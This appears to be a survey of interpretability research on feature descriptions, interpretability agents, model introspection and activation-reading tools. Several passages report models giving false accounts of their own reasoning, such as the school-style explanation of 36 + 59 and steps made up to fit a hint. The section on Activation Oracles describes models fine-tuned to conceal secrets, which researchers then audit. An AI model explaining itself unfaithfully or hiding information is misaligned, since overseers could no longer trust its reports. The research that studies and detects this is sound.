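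The inputs a feature responds to can differ a lot from its effect on the model's output. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, that responds to words like "on" and to certain verbs. Its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A description based only on inputs would miss this effect. Such gaps matter more now that researchers use feature descriptions as labels to train models to explain themselves.

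### Descriptions from weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried to describe features without example texts. Their method, WeightLens, uses a transcoder, a small network trained to imitate one of the target's ordinary layers with features that are mostly inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it passes on. In the simplest version, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

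activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. If the earlier feature's decoder vector is (1, 0, 2) and the later one's encoder vector is (3, 1, 1), the product in brackets is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. With an activation of 2, the contribution is 2 × 5 = 10. The activation changes with the input, but the 5 depends only on the weights, so it can be calculated without running the model.

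WeightLens, which doesn't need a language model to write explanations, similarly compares a feature's encoder vector with the vector for every token in the target's vocabulary. It keeps tokens whose connection to the feature is unusually strong and adds tokens from the descriptions of strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the target model on these candidates and drops any that don't activate the feature. Finally, a simple language tool merges different forms of a word.

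WeightLens found valid descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, its descriptions were generally clearer than those written from example texts, and the matching inputs activated the features more reliably. But the features responded more often to things that the descriptions left out. Many features depend on context, so a list of single words cannot describe them. Existing methods also did poorly on the features that WeightLens could not describe.

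This is only partly weight reading, because many of the weights belong to the transcoder, which approximates the target and is trained on the target's activations, and because the last check needs forward passes. Descriptions from weights also did no better at predicting a feature's effect on the output, where every method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested scored low. They think the low scores may be partly due to the test, because other features can compensate for a change to one.

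### Agents that run their own experiments

In 2024 Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT let the reader model choose its own examples. Their system, MAIA, was built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA writes code to find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. It can then revise its explanation and try again.

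MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron activated most strongly by images of people in formal dress and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA tested facial expressions, chins and neckties separately as explanations. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. The original images could hardly have distinguished between the last two explanations, because chins and neckties tend to appear together.

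Atkinson and Feucht describe how the team compared MAIA's descriptions of neurons with those from MILAN and from people who had the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each description into seven image prompts that should excite the neuron and seven unrelated ones, making 42 prompts per neuron. A separate copy of GPT-4 then used each description to choose the seven prompts most likely to excite the neuron and the seven least likely. The better the description, the larger the difference in the neuron's response to the two sets of images. MAIA outperformed MILAN, and its descriptions were often about as good as people's. In a second test, on artificial neurons with known functions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to people's.

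Because the first test uses new images, an overly broad description will lose points. But the test measures only what excites a neuron. Like human researchers, MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its initial hypothesis or drew conclusions from very little evidence. The team reduced the false confirmations by having a separate copy of the model summarise the results.

Other researchers have since built on MAIA. SAIA, the system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), keeps most of MAIA's interface but can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual features, with up to 25 rounds of experiments for each.

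### How evaluations of agents can mislead

By 2026 researchers were using agents to explain circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together perform a particular task. Many of the components are attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent had to work out what each component did, and the researchers used GPT-5 to compare its answers with the published explanations.

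The agent did fairly well, making an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. The published explanations used to grade the answers were also less reliable than they should have been. One head in the language model Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head", which should attend mostly to the token before the current one. In 150 new examples, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have received a lower score, perhaps wrongly.

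A more serious problem was that Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each did. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the published ones, so the researchers could easily have missed the memorisation if they had not asked directly.

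To test whether Claude was answering from prior knowledge, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mix, and then fell sharply, so it relied on the evidence to some extent. At lower levels of noise, it may have been using its memory, or the pattern in the results may still have been visible.

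They also proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so an agent that groups heads by function should put interchangeable heads together. The agent's groups scored better than random ones, but on average worse than the experts' published groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, depending on the task, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

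In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, HYVE, mostly on 84 small transformers based on Tracr programs rather than on published circuits. Other researchers had retrained these networks to make their weights look more natural while keeping each component's original job, so the programs provided a correct answer for each of 163 components. HYVE examines a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts. The team also tried HYVE on ten components that take part in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

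| Model running HYVE | Correct type of component | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran without error | Llama-3-8B components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |

The percentages for type and task overstate how well the agent can read a network. There are only five types, and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44 per cent of the time. The agent also receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and may be able to guess the task from these without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task 77 per cent of the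 time, as often as HYVE did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it answered from the examples without loading the network.

The scores for written descriptions are lower and probably more informative, but they didn't predict the results on Llama-3-8B. Gemini had the best description score on the small networks, yet it got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. It often saw that a component's activity matched the answer and concluded that the component helped produce it, even where interventions showed little effect.

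## 2023 to 2026: what models say about their own workings without training for it

The agents in the previous section had to study a network from outside by running experiments on it. Asking the network itself would be much easier. Chatbots readily answer "How did you get that?", but the answer can come from several sources.

When a model explains how it did a task, it may repeat what its training text says about how people do that task. It may infer the explanation from its own visible output, as anyone else reading the conversation could. Or it may have some access to its internal state, the activations behind the answer, and only this is introspection. Suppose a chatbot has just sorted a list of names. It can repeat the common description of sorting and say that it compared first letters, and it can see from the list that it put surnames first. But it would need access to its internal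 state to report correctly that it had nearly chosen a different order, because the text doesn't show this.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection, including these three. First, the model's report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A chatbot that calls itself a transformer is accurate but does not meet the second condition, because it learned the phrase in training. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written.

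Finally, the model must have registered the state before reporting it. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that make a model say "love" and asking the model what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and then the stimulation makes it say "love". The answer is true and depends on the stimulated neurons, but the model had not recognised anything about itself before it finished the sentence. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

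### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's self-report with a trace of its computation. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. They could then follow which features activated which others as the copy answered a single prompt.

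The trace for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, and feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give the right answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

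When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the traced computation works differently. The researchers also traced the answer 95 within this longer conversation and found the same features, so Claude had not switched methods between the two prompts. Its account is right that the 6 and the 9 matter together, but it could have learned that step from any textbook.

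The researchers think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights. The explanations people write about arithmetic don't describe a network's features.

The trace is also incomplete. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what happens in the model. But they confirmed by intervention that the last-digit feature does arithmetic. It is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The addition case is therefore good evidence that a fluent self-explanation can be wrong, although one case can't show how often this happens.

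### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can look for unfaithful explanations by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint caused the choice, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. This test doesn't require tracing the model's internal computation. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models make up explanations for predictions driven by such biases. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a parallel to its own.

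Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares Claude's written reasoning with a trace of its internal computation in a few cases. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the trace contained the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the trace contained no sign of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested number.

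Hint experiments work well for exposing unfaithful explanations, but they can't demonstrate introspection, because the hint is in the prompt and a model can report using it just by rereading the conversation. A model that mentioned every hint would be more useful to its users, but it might have no access to its own activations.

### Predicting and naming its own behaviour

Comparing a model with a second one is a better test, because it controls for what an outsider could know. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, summarise two results from 2025 that suggest some real self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model did, even though they had trained the second model on the first one's outputs. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as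 making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked.

Neither result shows that a model knows how it works. A model can predict what it would answer by working out the answer, which gives it an advantage over an outsider but no information about the process. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector in the activations can account for a model's ability to name its learned behaviours. If that vector makes both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, the model will describe itself correctly in the same way as Lindsey's imagined model says "love".

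The advantage is also inconsistent. In another 2025 paper, Song and colleagues found that some smaller models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method gives the experimenter an internal state whose content is known in advance. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern, v, to the activations h in one layer while the model answered a question:

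new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In a made-up example with three activations, the "bread" prompt gives (4, 1, 2) and the average is (3, 1, 0). Subtracting the average gives v = (1, 0, 2). If h is (5, 2, 1) and α is 2, the new activations are h + αv = (7, 2, 5).

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The model must first answer yes or no. This matters because an injected "bread" pattern should make the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely.

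Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said that it had noticed something, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word for that concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

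In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection came in a late layer, the model sometimes wrote that it noticed nothing, produced "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, called this odd, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. It had inferred the injection from its own output. Strong injections made the model talk about the concept instead of answering, or produce garbled text.

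Two results suggest that the injected patterns do more than make the model likelier to say yes. When Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, the model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also found that reversed patterns (−v instead of v) were about as effective as the originals. If v made "yes" more likely because it pointed partly in a "yes" direction, −v should have made "yes" less likely.

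Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran a similar test on Google's open model Gemma3-27B. For pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, they injected the difference between the two concepts' patterns and, separately, the reverse of that difference. In 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which couldn't happen if a single direction made it say "yes".

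In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model would call a word intentional when it hadn't chosen it. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as though the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. Its claim that it had intended the word was still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

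### Results in open models

Lindsey tested only Anthropic's own models, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on them. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two very large open models, with 821 concepts instead of 50. Both models reported injections far more often than they named them correctly, and neither reported an injection when there was none. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made the test harder by injecting a concept only during the first exchange of a conversation, then removing it before asking about it. In the default condition, their 32-billion-weight Qwen model rarely reported the injection. It did much better when given a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

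| Study and model | Reports an injection when there is one | Also names it correctly | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, by layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma3-27B, at a low strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
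| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: the same model, with the document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of sampling answers. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

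Lederman and Mahowald's controls revealed a bigger problem. In many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even in layers without this problem, the injection could make it agree to strange claims. At one setting, 29 per cent of its coherent answers affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either claim, so a general tendency to agree does not fully explain its reports, but it accounts for a lot of the raw detection rate.

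In the 4,733 cases where Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. This answer comes from the model's prior, and a model reading familiar-looking weights might answer in the same way. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, but they weren't.

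Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. Two more experiments support this conclusion. In the first, they wrote the injected word into the model's earlier reply as a visible clue. Correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection rose by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. The model then mentioned the concept much less often, which suggests that many correct answers came from the injection making the model produce the word. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma.

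Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) influential psychological account, in which people notice that something has affected them and then make up an explanation of what it was.

### Introspection or a general alarm

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most direct criticism. It requires that a model be unable to pass a test of introspection using clues in the input, and that the test distinguish representing an internal state from only being affected by it. The paper re-examines two kinds of experiment. In the first, a model must predict labels that researchers have calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so those results don't establish that models have privileged access to their internal states. In the second, the model must detect tampering with its activations,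 as in Lindsey's test. Models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from changes to the input, which suggests that they were detecting anomalies in general.

Lindsey found that models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected over the same words, so they don't simply mistake the injection for text. But his question told the model whether to report the text or the "thought". Singh and colleagues ask the harder question of whether the model can tell what kind of interference has taken place. A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports the critics here. Their model did about as well when they falsely told it in the prompt that they had fine-tuned its weights as when they correctly told it that they had changed its activations.

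Singh and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-72B does not reproduce the detection effect in their set-up. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replied that they too found weak detection in this model without an extra document, with 55 per cent accuracy where chance is 50. With any of their five documents, including filler text and a passage about gardening, accuracy rose to between 79 and 94 per cent. The model can therefore show the effect, but the effect looks fragile. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is below chance.

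Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also reply that their model carries information about which concept they injected. When it had to choose from a numbered list of nine, its internal scores identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". These scores come from a late layer under the best of 24 prompts. Random noise could not produce these results. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the scores may only show that the injected pattern is still present, not that the model has recognised it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking.

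*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses the term "first-order leakage" for cases where an injection alters a report without any part of the model representing the change. For better tests, the paper proposes using injections too weak to alter the output measurably, because a model cannot detect those by noticing that its writing has become odd. It also proposes removing the injection before questioning the model, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, and argues that an overall detection rate should never count as evidence that a model represents itself.

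In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Hahami and colleagues instead asked models which of several sentences an injection had affected. This is a clear improvement on the original test, because a general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose the right sentence.

### Which states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached the problem from the other side, by looking for the internal representations that a model is able to report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J for each layer:

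J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

The researchers score every word in the vocabulary by multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final layer into words. High-scoring words are those that these activations would tend to make the model say at some point, even if not next. They call the part of the activations made up of the patterns for a few such words the "J-space".

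They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, Claude said that it had thought of rugby. They then made ordinary concept patterns by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

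This is partly true by construction, since the lens selects patterns for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same patterns also matter for silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Many other processes bypass the J-space. To break lines of text at a consistent width, Claude must keep track of the number of characters, but no number appears in the J-space while it does so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they replaced the forties with the sixties in the J-space, Claude answered 65, but the same replacement did not affect where it broke lines. So Claude can report a quantity that it normally uses without putting it into words.

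The researchers also ran a version of the injection test, but they began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment measures whether Claude can name an injected thought, not whether it notices one. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question. Some answers that seem made up may therefore accurately report a word that happened to be active, even though nobody injected it.

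### Are there limits in principle?

Even if models improved, a description in words would still be far smaller than the computation it describes, which is one reason to doubt self-explanation. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity.

This rules out a complete account, but a short one can still contain the steps that matter. In questions like the one about the spider, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space part of the intermediate idea accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the rest. The report "I thought of a spider" would therefore be a faithful, useful explanation.

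A model that reported "spiders" would not be explaining how it got there from webs. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model could report those values correctly without being able to explain how it added 4 to 17. Claude got that kind of question wrong when asked about 36 + 59. So far, there is much better evidence that models can report the contents of a computation than that they can report its method.

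Another argument is that training rewards self-reports for being plausible rather than accurate. There is good evidence that training can suppress accurate reports. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this also suppresses true reports. The altered model still detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1 per cent of trials.

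But training also seems to create the ability. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Further training on the better answers alone did not produce it. The pairs did not need to be about introspection, since every subject the researchers tried worked to some extent.

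Macar and colleagues also worked out part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features suppress a "yes" answer by default, and an injection activates features in earlier layers that switch them off. So the harm done by training is not a fundamental limit, and different training might produce more accurate reports. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers can teach a model to give them without using the internal state it is asked about.

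The last argument is that by the time anyone asks a model how it reached an answer, the forward pass that produced the answer is over. But transformers keep a cache of intermediate results from earlier words, which later passes can use. Because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed their injection before asking about it, the model must have used this cache. Past states therefore remain available, at least when they contain a strong artificial signal.

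In their model, the problem often arose in the final layers. The probability of a "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64 and came close to 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two larger models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that assistant training, the scarcity of such claims in ordinary text, or the strangeness of the question might explain the drop, but they did not test these explanations. The features that hold back a "yes" in Gemma could be part of the same effect.

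The one restriction the architecture imposes is that information in a transformer can move to later layers and later words, but never back to earlier layers. What the last few layers compute can reach the earlier ones only through words the model has already written, which anyone else can read too.

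## 2024 to 2026: models trained to put activations into words

Information flows only one way through a transformer, but researchers can copy an activation from a middle or late layer, insert it near the start of another run in place of a word's representation, and ask the model about it in plain language. Since 2024, several groups have built models that read activations this way. Most of the debate is about whether their answers come from the activation, the text that produced it, or what the reading model learned in training.

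### Inserting an activation into a prompt

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that list without changing its length. An activation from any layer is therefore the same size as a token's representation at the input and can take its place. A researcher runs the target model on some text and records an activation, then gives the reader model a prompt containing a question and a placeholder, such as "?", and inserts the activation at the placeholder.

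SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, put activations into words without training the reader, which is normally a second copy of the target. Both methods insert the activation of a single token into the reader (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). The reader's prompt can be a question or an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". Evaluations of Patchscopes usually repeat the insertion at every layer of the reader and generously count a success if any of the resulting answers is right. If the reader comes from a different model family, researchers must first fit a conversion between the two models' activations.

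Ordinary training never gives a model middle-layer activations as input, so a reader without further training may not be able to interpret them. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the reader on questions and answers. The target receives an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and then has a conversation. The reader receives one layer's activations for every token, or sometimes only for the tokens in the conversation, and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answers because they know the instructions.

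### Readers that need only the text

Suppose the target model reads "United States" and the reader model, given the target's activations, answers that the currency is the dollar. The activations may contain the target's knowledge of currencies, or they may contain only the words "United States", and the reader, also a language model, may have supplied the dollar from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested this by removing the activations. On six tasks, such as matching countries to currencies and athletes to sports, they gave an ordinary copy of the model only the input text and the question. The table gives the average accuracy.

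| What the answering model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All activations from one layer (LatentQA) | 64% | 61% |
| The input text, with no activations | 64% | 68% |

They also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the rebuilt text again averaged 64 per cent. These tasks therefore cannot rule out that the LatentQA reader works by recovering the text, though the result doesn't prove that it does. Earlier papers had used the same tasks as evidence for the methods.

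A fairer test needs a target trained on facts that the reader hasn't been trained on. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on them but not the reader. When the attributes suited the names, the LatentQA reader gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When the attributes were made up too, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question. In the shuffled case, the readers' answers matched the original, plausible attributes better than the ones the target had learned, because the readers were relying on what the names suggested.

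The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the reader contained the invented facts and the target did not. A reader that reported only what was in the target should have failed. The LatentQA reader still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues used models of only about 8 billion weights, and they don't conclude that putting activations into words is hopeless. But their results mean that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reader has read the activations if it could have got the answer from the text or from its own training.

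### Activation Oracles

Three months later, in *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues from several organisations, including Anthropic, trained LatentQA readers on much more varied data. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target with an adapter. It adds each recorded activation v to the activation h at a placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

new h = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

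If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so the new activation is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size.

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 come from LatentQA, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. This task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 graphics processor.

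The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each one for its word, recorded its activations as it declined, and asked the oracle for the secret. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Other versions of Gemma had learned whether their user was male or female and to deny knowing it. The oracle identified the user's gender correctly 97 per cent of the time.

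These results are a good reply to Li and colleagues, because neither secret was in the prompt and the oracle had never learned either one. The choice of activations also mattered. A reader trained only on the LatentQA data found the secret word 4.4 per cent of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6 per cent when given only those from the token that opens the assistant's reply. On one of the three kinds of secret that the researchers tried, however, the oracle did worse than a method that didn't read activations and instead let the model continue a user message beginning "The secret is".

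Another test used six models fine-tuned partly on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The researchers ran each model and its original version on a harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the difference to the oracle. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but did not detect anything wrong. Karvonen and colleagues regard this as close to the highest achievable score, because only one of the six models misbehaved outside the topic of its fine-tuning. However, the models still gave bad advice on that topic, which an auditor would want to know.

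The researchers also made their own version of the shuffled biographies. Given only "My name is" and a person's name, the oracles for the open models recovered about 14 per cent of the attributes, against 5 per cent for an untrained reader. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35 per cent. So the reader gets some of the target's knowledge, but not most of it. This may be partly because of the targets, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

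More varied training data helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, training on all three kinds of data gave the best result, and in the other two it came within error of the best. Adding kinds of data also adds examples, so to test variety alone, the researchers trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one trained with 60 per cent of its examples on predicting nearby text did better on most measures than the one trained only on question-and-answer data. Training on the full million examples helped further.

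The oracles often guess, and they are not trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic researchers who later trained their own oracles found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the reply was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles remain hard to evaluate, because one that reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that can do as well as one that reads the answer from the activations. It traces part of the problem to the training data, including the text-prediction task, and reports partial improvements from using better conversations and activations from several layers.

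### Natural-language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders, which need no labels for their main training. One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the paragraphs leave out something important, the rebuilt activation should differ from the original, and the size of the difference is the training signal for both models.

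For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the error is the squared distance between them, |h − ĥ|². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose that h is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the mean activation is (1, −1). The reconstruction has a squared error of 1² + 0² = 1, while guessing the mean gives 2² + 2² = 8. If every activation had these same errors, the fraction explained would be 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

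The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient training, because its output can be compared with the correct activation. The verbaliser has no correct text for comparison, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

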